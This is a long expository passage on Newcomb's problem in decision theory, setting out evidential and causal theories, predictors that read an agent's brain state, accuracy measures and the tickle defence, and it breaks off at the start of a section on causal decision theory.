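# Decision Theory When a Predictor Reads the Agent's Present State

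## Newcomb's problem and predictors who examine the agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent chooses between two options whose payoffs depend on an earlier prediction of her choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It remains in the literature because the two leading theories of rational choice appear to give opposite answers.

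In one common version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday and uses the scan to forecast what she will do on Tuesday. The predictor then prepares two boxes. A transparent box always holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects her to take both. Nobody touches the boxes after that. On Tuesday the agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). She knows the whole arrangement, including the predictor's good record with other people, but not what the predictor forecast in her case.

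| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The details of Newcomb's problem vary a good deal between authors. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow describes an evil genius who scanned your brain several years ago and is right only 60% of the time.

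### Two arguments and three theories

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record of accuracy. Nearly everyone who has won the million took only the opaque box. If the agent does the same, the predictor has very probably foreseen it and put the million inside. If she takes both boxes, the predictor has very probably foreseen that too, and she gets only $1,000.

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor either filled the opaque box yesterday or left it empty, and nothing the agent does today can change what is in it. If the box contains the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, while taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both brings $1,000, while taking only the opaque box brings nothing. The agent is $1,000 better off taking both boxes in either case, so decision theorists call two-boxing the dominant option.

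An agent's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by her credence that she will get it, so a ticket with a 0.3 chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $30. Both camps want the agent to maximise expected value, but they disagree about which credences to use as weights. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten. If the agent weights each payoff by her credence that she will get it given that she performs the act, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If she instead uses her unconditional credence that the million is in the box, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever that credence is.

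Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that has the best results wherever that procedure's output matters. On the standard understanding, EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing, though Gallow adds that this understanding is "by no means universal". FDT also recommends one-boxing, as does its forerunner, which Yudkowsky presents in *Timeless Decision Theory*. That theory extends the networks causal theorists use and represents the decision-maker as a computational process.

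### How philosophers divide

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but he wrote that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the 2018 collection, quotes this passage from Nozick's original article.

Later surveys of professional philosophers show a lean towards two-boxing but no consensus. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.0% of 1,071 philosophers accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.8% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among those who took a side, the split was roughly 56 to 44 in favour of two-boxing. Spencer reports a split of about 60 to 40 in the earlier survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. PhilPeople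 warns against comparing the two sets of results, because the surveys had different populations and parameters, so these figures are not good evidence of a drift towards one-boxing.

People outside the profession may instead favor one-boxing. After Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American* in 1974, 652 readers sent in answers, and 483 of them (about 74%) said they would one-box. Those readers chose to respond, so the figure is weak evidence about anyone else.

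The question in the 2020 survey was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It did not state how accurate the predictor is or how it works. Some respondents who gave different answers may well have had different predictors in mind.

### The state-reading predictor

Most statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify how the predictor works. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for example, gives a deliberately terse formulation, meant to capture what most authors see as the essence of the problem, and requires only that the predictor be highly accurate. This is enough to make the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing conflict, but not to determine whether such a predictor could exist or what the agent can infer about the opaque box from her act.

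A state-reading predictor forecasts an agent's choice from the agent's internal state at an earlier moment, without seeing the future. At the reading time, t0, the predictor examines this state, which might be that of a brain or, for an artificial agent, a program and the contents of its memory. The predictor then makes a forecast and sets the payoffs before the agent acts at the choice time, t1.

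Nothing that first occurs after t0 can therefore affect the forecast. If the forecast and the act still tend to match, it is because they have a common cause, the agent's state at t0. That state shapes the scan, which in turn shapes the contents of the box, and it also shapes the deliberation that leads to her act. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) bases its treatment of the problem on this structure, with the agent's psychological make-up as the cause of both her choice and what she finds in the box. Her act has no causal effect on the money.

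The definition does not say how far apart t0 and t1 must be, and proposals vary widely. Gallow's evil genius makes its prediction years ahead, while Peter Slezak has suggested building a predictor that uses brain recordings (EEG) to detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, dismisses Slezak's idea as ridiculous, with reason, because the problem asks what a person should do on reflection, and the person needs time to reflect after the predictor has finished.

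### Joyce's conditions

In 2018 James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, listed five conditions that a decision must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. The first, which Gallow quotes in full, matters most for state-reading. It requires that, for each act A open to the agent, there is a "type-A" brain state and she is certain that she will do A at t1 if and only if she was in the type-A state at t0.

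This is a very strong requirement. The "if" means that anyone whose brain was in the one-boxing state on Monday will one-box on Tuesday. The "only if" means that nobody one-boxes from any other state. When an agent who believes both halves reaches for the single box, she learns for certain which type of state the scanner examined, but not what the predictor concluded from it.

Joyce's second condition addresses that gap by requiring the agent to believe that the prediction correlates with her brain state at t0. Under the two conditions together, the predictor can err only through a blurred scan or a misreading of it, because an agent in one type of state at t0 cannot perform the act that corresponds to the other type at t1. If the predictor classifies each type of state correctly nine times in ten, the forecast matches the act nine times in ten, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

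Neal matches Joyce's remaining conditions to items on his own list. The third corresponds to the requirement that the predictor makes the forecast after the examination, fills the boxes accordingly, and cannot change the contents later. Under the fourth, the forecast is correct with some probability given the act, and nothing the agent knows about herself should change that probability. Joyce lets the probability differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, while Neal, for simplicity, usually does not. Under the fifth, the agent may have thought about the problem before but remains free to reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

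That last item, the agent's freedom to reconsider, can look inconsistent with the brain-state condition, because Monday's state settles Tuesday's act. Neal says of his own version that "free" has its everyday meaning and does not imply indeterminism. The agent does weigh the arguments again on Tuesday, but her state on Monday already determined how that weighing would come out.

Some philosophers would say that Joyce has defined away the interesting cases. Gallow points to Reuben Stern, who suggests that a two-boxer should think the predictor may be unable to predict her choice, because it may be an intervention from outside the pattern that made other people predictable. An agent who thinks this fails Joyce's first condition, so by his definition she is not facing Newcomb's problem. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that a choice to one-box should count as causing the earlier prediction, which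 Joyce's definition also excludes. José Luis Bermúdez reserves the name for decisions on which EDT and CDT disagree, and denies that any realistic case qualifies. All of them appear in the same collection of essays, and Gallow's complaint that the contributors use the name inconsistently seems fair.

### Neal's conditions

Arif Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science-fictional, and Bermúdez has challenged its users to describe one case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the credences the case requires. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, aims to define the problem by describing a facility that someone with enough money and few scruples could build. He lists thirteen conditions the facility would have to satisfy.

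The participants are human beings, drawn from a group that includes eventual one-boxers, eventual two-boxers and people inclined to think carefully. They cannot all be perfectly rational, since perfectly rational people would all make the same choice and the predictor would have no differences to predict. Much of the predictor's skill will presumably lie in guessing which way of deciding, sensible or not, each participant will use. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The examination does not change the participants' thinking, apart from mundane effects such as boredom. Afterwards they have ample time to think, with pencil and paper. They care only about the money, in proportion to its amount, and only about this one episode. If they were going to play again, one-boxing now might lead to a better forecast next time, which would be an ordinary causal reason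 to one-box.

Neal rejects Joyce's brain-state requirement as "an undue restriction on how the Predictor operates", and adds that the brain state alone would not be enough for highly reliable prediction. His own predictor may measure the participant's height, weight and head size, look at the brain if that does no harm, and consult the participant's age, birthplace and course grades.

The charge of narrowness is correct about Newcomb's problem in general, because the puzzle requires only a forecast that correlates with the act and that the act cannot influence. A school transcript could supply such a forecast as well as a scanner could. But for someone asking what an agent should do when a predictor has read her present state, the restriction just defines the subject. The charge of insufficiency is harder to set aside, because a brain at t0 does not contain everything that will affect the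 act at t1. The deliberation room may be noisy, or the participant may find a coin in her pocket and decide to toss it. Joyce's condition removes such influences by stipulating that the agent is certain they make no difference, but a real agent would need some reason to be certain.

The condition Neal works hardest on is the one about self-knowledge. Write R for the predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction is correct given the act actually chosen. An outside observer might establish R from the record:

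P(predicted one | takes one) = P(predicted two | takes two) = R

The agent, however, knows a great deal that the observer's record leaves out. She knows where she lives, whether she has a headache, which arguments she has just remembered and which way she is leaning. Let B stand for all of it. Neal requires that

P(correct | takes one, and B) = P(correct | takes two, and B) = R

or at least that both probabilities lie within some small distance of R, since no real facility could meet the condition exactly. Without it, the observer's statistics have no grip on the agent's own decision.

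Neal shows how easily the condition fails by analysing a story from Viger and colleagues. In a game show, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. One, a single working parent, takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra learned only that the other was a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Viger and colleagues, who favour one-boxing, seem to be making fun of her. But she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly two-box and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. This knowledge screens off her act from the contents of the box, meaning that once she has it, her act gives her no further evidence about them. Nearly everyone would agree that two-boxing is then the right choice, and the story is not a Newcomb problem.

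The same problem can arise with a predictor who reads the agent's state. If the scanner detects only her initial inclination, and she can feel that inclination, she knows what the predictor saw. Higher accuracy helps a little. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she may suspect that she is among the 10% of people for whom the method fails. Neal remarks that when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, it is harder to believe oneself among the exceptional 0.01%.

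Randomising breaks the condition in another way. In Neal's example, every participant chooses at random. Half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can always tell which group a participant is in. It predicts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the 0.2 group. It reads each participant's state perfectly but is right only 80% of the time, both for one-boxers and for two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the predictor expected her to take one box, so the prediction is certain to be right if her randomiser selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects two. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal considers that restriction unmotivated, and about as odd as a penalty for using logarithms.

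### Other kinds of predictor

Several other predictors can produce the same payoff table and a similar track record. One way to tell them apart is to ask how each would handle an agent who does something new after the examination.

| Predictor | What the forecast depends on | Agent obeys a fair coin tossed after the examination | Agent changes her mind on meeting a new argument |
|---|---|---|---|
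| Reads the agent's state | Her internal state at t0 | Right half the time | Right only if the predictor also foresees the argument and its effect on her |
| Sees the future | The act itself | Right | Right |
| Uses group statistics or a gene | A class she belongs to | Right half the time | Right only if her new choice is typical of the class |
| Runs a copy of her | What the copy does | Right half the time, unless the predictor can reproduce the toss | Right if the copy meets the argument too |

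If the predictor sees the future, the predictor bases the prediction on the act itself, so the contents of the box depend on what the agent does at t1. The argument for two-boxing then loses its main premise. Nozick said he would not consider influence running backwards in time, and most later authors follow him.

A predictor who relies on group statistics need not know anything about how the individual thinks. Neal's leading example sorts people into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. He thinks this could work with moderate accuracy using present-day means, because almost any trait differs somewhat between groups. Carriers of a gene that disposed them to one-box would form the same sort of category, except that their membership would date from conception. In both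 cases the agent could think the matter through from scratch, reach the opposite conclusion, and still belong to the same category. A detailed scan is different because it may capture the dispositions that are about to produce the agent's reasoning.

The hardest distinction to draw is between reading a state and running a copy. A predictor who scans a brain and then simulates it does both. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting your choice "you-complete", by analogy with the hardest problems in a given class in computer science. On this view, a reliable predictor must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. Neal had earlier reached a similar view in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, concluding that the only plausible way to predict accurately is to measure the brain and then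 simulate it. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would itself be conscious. The agent could not then tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and if she were the simulation, her choice would help to cause what goes into the box.

Both authors discuss very accurate predictors. A predictor who is right 60% or even 90% of the time might rely only on a statistical regularity in people's scans, without running anything that thinks. The common-cause picture applies to such a predictor without complication.

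### Measuring how good a predictor is

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor's accuracy should be stated separately for one-boxers and two-boxers, because the overall rate can mislead. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people take both boxes, and that a predictor always predicts two-boxing without examining anyone. It is right 99% of the time overall, but its accuracy is 100% for two-boxers and zero for one-boxers. The opaque box is always empty, so the one person in a hundred who trusts the 99% figure and leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing.

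A skilled predictor might be right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Among 1,000 people from the same population, this predictor would be right about 891 of the 990 two-boxers and 9 of the 10 one-boxers. The overall accuracy is 90%, nine percentage points below that of the predictor who never looks. Yet with the skilled predictor, a one-boxer finds the million nine times in ten, and a two-boxer finds it one time in ten.

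With the same figures, the skilled predictor puts the million in 108 boxes, 9 for one-boxers and 99 for two-boxers whom the scan misclassified. Its forecasts of one-boxing are therefore right only about 8% of the time. This does not weaken the case for one-boxing, which depends on the probability of each forecast given the agent's choice, rather than the probability of her choice given the forecast. R gives the former.

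Isaac Levi raised the underlying difficulty in 1975. As Neal recounts it, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean a high overall rate of correct forecasts, which does not determine the accuracy given each act, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal's remedy is to require the same R for both acts, so that R measures the predictor's skill whatever the mix of participants. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford have also called the problem underspecified, because it can be read as making forecast and choice statistically independent. The predictor who always says "two" fits that reading. Neal objects that it discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill.

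With the standard payoffs, EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor's reliability, R, exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Nozick thought that people would disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would respond, and the literature supports Neal to the extent that it routinely uses modest figures, such as Gallow's 60% in the review and 90% or 95% in various papers by Ahmed and others.

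A predictor is reliable if R is high, inerrant if it is in fact never wrong, and infallible if it could not be wrong. An inerrant predictor can be unreliable or fallible. Someone who forecasts five choices by tossing a coin has one chance in 32 of getting them all right, and if that person does so and then retires, the record is inerrant even though the reliability was always 50%. A brain scanner might never make a mistake, even though a slammed door would have led one participant to choose differently and made the scanner's prediction wrong.

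Authors do not always distinguish infallibility from inerrancy. Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* defines an infallible predictor as one who is "certainly actually correct", which is closer to inerrancy plus the agent's certainty of it, and argues that it is irrational to treat such a predictor as a special case. The agent's certainty is a further requirement, since a predictor could be perfect without anyone having good grounds to be sure of it. Neal declines to discuss R = 1 partly because, even if a perfect predictor were physically possible, he finds it hard to see how a participant could be absolutely certain of facing one.

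## What evidential decision theory advises

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be if the agent learned that she was going to perform them. The version that most philosophers discuss comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. Its formula weights V(S & A), the value of doing an act A in a state of the world S such as "the opaque box is full", by the agent's credence in S given that she does A:

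evidential value of A = Σ P(S | A) × V(S & A), summed over the states S

For a scanner of reliability R, this gives:

one box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0 = $1,000,000 × R

both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × R

The two values are equal when R is 0.5005, the threshold given earlier. If the scanner is right 60% of the time, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so evidential decision theory advises one-boxing.

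Taking both boxes always adds $1,000, a thousandth of the big prize. In general, then, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. This difference in credence, the evidential gap, is 0.2 for the 60% scanner. It is zero for the predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone, so EDT recommends two-boxing against that predictor.

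The formula uses the agent's own credences, so if she has some access to the state the scanner examined, her gap may be much smaller than one would expect from other people's records.

### The tickle defence

A medical example shows how this access might matter. Suppose a gene causes lung cancer and, by a separate route, causes people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy smoking learns of the correlation. EDT appears to advise her to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz's commentary on a chapter by Arif Ahmed, notes that almost everyone considers this bad advice. The usual reply is that the gene presumably works by producing an urge to smoke, and she can feel whether she has that urge. Once she accounts for the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so EDT lets her smoke.

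The urge screens off the act from the gene, meaning that P(S | A & T) = P(S | T), where T is the urge, A the act and S the gene. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a tickle in the left little finger that an agent feels if and only if the opaque box is full. If she knows about the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

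Nobody expects a convenient tickle in every case. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has something that does the same work, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle. Eells's argument has three premises:

1. The agent's earlier state influences her act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the rational choice.
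2. The agent believes that premise 1 is true.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are when she chooses.

Khan (2023) sets out the following argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the state the scanner looks for, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. By premise 1, C makes no difference to the act A once T is given, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C). By premise 3, the agent is certain of T, so for her P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so A is also no evidence about C for her. If the reading is connected to her act only through C, the act is no evidence about the reading either. EDT then recommends two-boxing, because the only difference between the options is the extra $1,000.

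Suppose 2,000 people enter a facility. When the scanner reads them, half lean towards taking one box and half towards taking two. The scanner detects only this leaning, with 95% accuracy, and 90% of people later act on their leaning.

| Leaning at the reading time | Final choice | People | Boxes with the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 900 | 855 |
| One box | Both boxes | 100 | 95 |
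| Two boxes | One box | 100 | 5 |
| Two boxes | Both boxes | 900 | 45 |

The million is found by 860 of the 1,000 people who one-box and 140 of the 1,000 who two-box. For an agent who knows only these totals, the predictor has R = 0.86, and under EDT one-boxing is worth $860,000 and two-boxing $141,000. Now suppose she notices that she leans towards one box. Among people with that leaning, 95% find the million whether they take one box or both, so one-boxing is worth $950,000 to her and two-boxing $951,000. If she notices the opposite leaning, one-boxing is worth $50,000 and two-boxing $51,000. If she follows EDT, she takes both boxes in either case, although she would have one-boxed if she had been unable to tell which way she leaned.

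The example works because the scanner detects only what the agent can feel. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that a predictor might also consider whether she will follow through on her inclination. If a better scanner correctly predicts 86% of the final choices among people who lean as she does, her choice is still evidence about the prediction even when she knows her leaning. The gap is again 0.72, so EDT recommends taking one box.

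Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar variation on the smoking case, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed answers that the agent's only real option is then to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this answer, but it is less helpful against a scanner that can foresee changes of mind, because an agent who reconsiders and takes the other box has not failed at something she was trying to do.

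Premise 1 is also more plausible for a craving than for Newcomb's problem. Neal's participants all want money and have the same beliefs about the boxes. The eventual one-boxers differ from the others mostly in how they reason from those beliefs to a choice. Eells set this kind of influence aside by assuming that the agent considers any effect of the common cause on her decision rule too slight to matter, but a good scanner might read that rule.

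David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, objected to premise 3. He granted that the defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that an agent who uses a theory must have access to the quantities it requires her to weigh. Schwarz denies that she needs this access, because decision theory requires her choices to maximise expected value relative to her actual beliefs and desires, and she could manage this without knowing what they are.

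### Evidence that emerges during deliberation

Jeffrey explained the source of the self-knowledge differently. An agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so her initial ones need not screen anything off. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident about what she will choose. That changes her credence about the box, which may change how she values the acts and therefore what she expects to choose.

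The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this loop and found that it need not end in two-boxing. Let p be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes. In his model, p rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls while one-boxing does. The evidential gap is widest when she is undecided and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.8 when p is one half and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p). An undecided agent sees a large advantage in one-boxing, so p falls and the gap shrinks. When p reaches about 0.0003, the gap is down to 0.001, the two acts have equal value, and deliberation stops. She ends up about 99.97% sure that she will take one box and can never remove the remaining doubt. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than 99.97% sure of it.

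Huttegger objects that this agent stops thinking too early. The two acts have equal value for her, but her choice is still evidence about the box, so further reflection might tell her more. Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional credences, P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes), change separately from p, which follows the same rule as in Skyrms's model. The two credences move towards each other as she learns about her own inclinations, and once they are equal they stay equal.

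Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.9 that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she one-boxes, and 0.1 that it does if she two-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so at first she becomes more inclined to one-box. When the credences have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, one-boxing still leads by $600,000 to $401,000. At 0.5004 and 0.4996, two-boxing leads by $500,600 to $500,400, and she starts to become more inclined to two-box. In Huttegger's model, this kind of deliberation always ends with the agent certain that she will take both boxes.

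This improves on Skyrms's model, but it assumes that the two credences converge. Huttegger does not think they always do. The agent may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and then no amount of reflection will give her the predictor's knowledge. Huttegger describes her as lacking "integrity", meaning that she does not regard her choice as resting purely on her credences, her values and a decision rule she endorses. Anyone who faces a sufficiently good brain scanner may be in this uncomfortable position. With the standard payoffs, the credences must also converge almost completely, because a remaining gap of 0.002 is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

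Khan shows that the model's success with Newcomb's problem does not carry over to every problem involving a predictor. In the Death in Damascus example, Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where she will be and is waiting there. Survival is worth 10 units to her and fleeing costs 1. Let x be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so she is indifferent when x + y = 0.9.

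If Death is 99% reliable, Tereza starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99. If the two credences move towards each other at the same rate, they meet at 0.5, their sum remains 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If y does nearly all the moving, both end up close to 0.01, and she becomes certain that she will flee. Versions of CDT in which the agent deliberates towards an equilibrium instead recommend fleeing with a probability of about 0.474. Khan finds that Huttegger's process reaches that figure only if the two credences move at unequal rates and become equal at just the right moment. In Newcomb's problem the path does not matter, because every route to equality passes through the point where the gap between the credences is 0.001.

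Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes a case in which the credences converge but EDT still departs from CDT. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that the manager stocks popcorn according to very reliable predictions of what he will do. Going to the counter would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. As he deliberates, he becomes convinced that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end he would believe this whether or not he went, and he goes. Sobel thinks he clearly should have stayed in his seat, because he was nearly sure at the start that there was none. An evidentialist could answer that he learned something about himself while deliberating. But the case shows that removing the gap between the credences is enough to make EDT agree with CDT only when one option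 is better in every state, as two-boxing is.

### When the earlier state settles the act

Joyce's first condition ties each act to a type of brain state, which raises a more basic difficulty for the tickle defence. If the agent becomes certain which state she was in, she also becomes certain what she will do, so her credence in the other act is zero.

Jeffrey's theory defines P(S | A), the credence in state S conditional on act A, as P(S & A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined when P(A) is zero. An agent who knows that she was in the two-boxing state gives one-boxing zero credence, so she cannot use EDT to evaluate it. Her self-knowledge does not screen off the act, because that would require comparing her credences conditional on each act, and those conditional on one-boxing are undefined.

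Being almost certain of her state does not change how much her choice affects the probability she assigns to the box being full. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that she was in the two-boxing state, and that the scanner classifies each state correctly nine times in ten. If she nevertheless one-boxes, then by Joyce's condition she was in the one-boxing state after all, and the box is full with probability 0.9. If she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.1. The difference is 0.8, as it was before she knew anything about her state, and it would be 0.8 at any level of confidence below certainty. Introspection could eliminate this difference only if it revealed how the scanner had classified her.

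Schwarz makes a related point about deliberation in the smoking case. An agent who is certain that she will smoke learns nothing by supposing that she smokes, but she has already made up her mind, and the value of not smoking is undefined. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. If, under premise 3 of Eells's argument, the agent knows her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires, she may be able to calculate her own choice, and the same problem arises.

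Jeffrey tried for a time to avoid the difficulty by distinguishing the decision from the act. His view, ratificationism, was that an agent should make only decisions she would still endorse supposing she had made them. Suppose she has decided to one-box, so the box is 90% likely to be full. If an accident unrelated to the forecast then made her take both boxes, she could expect $901,000, compared with $900,000 from taking one. Of the two decisions, only two-boxing therefore passes the test.

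Jeffrey had abandoned ratificationism by 1983. According to Sobel, he did so because of another case from van Fraassen, in which whatever makes one prisoner depart from a decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. Joyce's condition has a similar effect on Newcomb's problem. If the agent decided on one box but somehow took both, she would have to conclude that the scanner had examined a two-boxing brain. Taking both would then be worth $101,000, so the decision to one-box would pass the test.

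Philosophers also dispute whether an agent can have credences about her own options while choosing among them. Liu and Price trace the doubt to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi; Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Ahmed, Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz find the case for this view weak or clearly mistaken. If Levi is right, the deliberation models have no p to track, and Jeffrey's definition of conditional credence cannot be applied to the agent's options, because it divides by her credence in each one.

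The tickle defence therefore applies only to agents whose earlier state does not determine their act. When the state determines the act and the agent has not yet decided, EDT recommends one-boxing.

### Whether realistic agents face a conflict

Bermúdez denies that EDT and CDT ever disagree in a realistic case, and his reasoning is close to Eells's. In Gallow's account of the argument, a realistic agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so P(S | A) equals P(S), and EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. Eells wanted to show that EDT gives good advice in Newcomb's problem, but Bermúdez concludes that Newcomb problems, as he defines them, do not arise. Spencer describes Bermúdez's claim as being that ideal agents could not possibly face a Newcomb problem, and notes that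 the other contributors to the same collection argue or assume that such problems are possible.

The weak point is the assumption that the information readily available to the agent includes everything her act could reveal. A scanner might combine thousands of measurements, and she has no general reason to think that introspection gives her all the information they contain. Neal offers his realistic facility as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge.

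Schwarz suggests an even simpler set-up. You have swallowed a pill that prevents you from forming memories of the next few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box, and lets you take either the opaque box alone or both. He says that you faced the same choice yesterday after taking the same pill. If you took only the opaque box yesterday, it contains $1,000 today; if you took both, it is empty. The money will go to your favourite charity. You have seen the experimenter correctly foresee many other people's choices, although those people may have been paid actors. Schwarz thinks many people in this position would give the story a credence above 0.8, and the problem requires only that the subject believe it.

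With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing if the gap exceeds 0.01. However long you examine your motives, today's choice is good evidence of yesterday's until you have made up your mind. Bermúdez could say that an ideal agent would infer yesterday's choice from her motives. But she would then also know what she was about to do today, and would have no decision left to make.

### Choices as interventions

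In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek proposed another way to reach two-boxing from EDT's formula. They distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. An intervention, in their technical sense, sets the agent's act without being caused by anything else in the causal model. Their argument relies on the causal Markov condition, under which, roughly, two things are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have already conditioned on an effect they share.

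An intervention to one-box has no such connection with the contents of the opaque box. If the agent treats her choice as an intervention, her credence that the box is full should be the same for both options. Whatever that credence is, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. Glymour and Meek conclude, in a passage Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, that the dispute between EDT and CDT "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" but on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides.

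Stern points out that an agent who faces a good predictor should not believe that she is intervening, because the predictor has been right about people like her and she has no reason to think herself an exception. A two-boxer can reply that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. On this view, the agent should admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, but choose as if she were. This advice is strange for someone whose brain has been scanned, because it applies to a situation she thinks she is probably not in.

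Schwarz adds that interventions may not be available to the agent. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in her brain made her take one box, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, but they would not be something she did.

Stern also finds a gap in the argument itself. The causal Markov condition concerns objective chances, and an agent who is unsure of the chances can rationally treat causally unconnected things as evidence for each other. Suppose she thinks the chance of her one-boxing and the chance of the box being full are equally likely to be both 0.8 or both 0.2. Under either hypothesis, her choice and the box's contents are independent. But one-boxing makes the higher chances more credible, which raises her credence that the box is full from 0.5 to 0.68, while two-boxing lowers it to 0.32. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $680,000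 compared with $321,000 for two-boxing.

One of Stern's remedies requires an agent making a genuine choice to be certain of the chances of her options. In the example, her act would then no longer be evidence about which hypothesis was true, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. To handle agents with foreknowledge of what their choices will lead to, Stern introduces a stronger requirement that every option have the same chance. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern acknowledges that these requirements may be too demanding. The stronger one excludes anyone whose upbringing or personality makes one option more likely than the other, and anyone whose brain state on Monday settles what she does on Tuesday.

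Gallow accepts that EDT's advice depends on whether the agent can choose in a way that the predictor cannot foresee. EDT recommends choosing both boxes in that way if she can, and taking one box otherwise. But Gallow denies that this makes the disagreement between EDT and CDT about the nature of choice, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not the predictor can foresee her choice.

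## What causal decision theory advises

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing however reliable the scanner is. Its formula rests on what David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the formula, in which K stands for a dependency hypothesis:

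causal value of A = Σ P(K) × V(K & A), summed over the dependency hypotheses K

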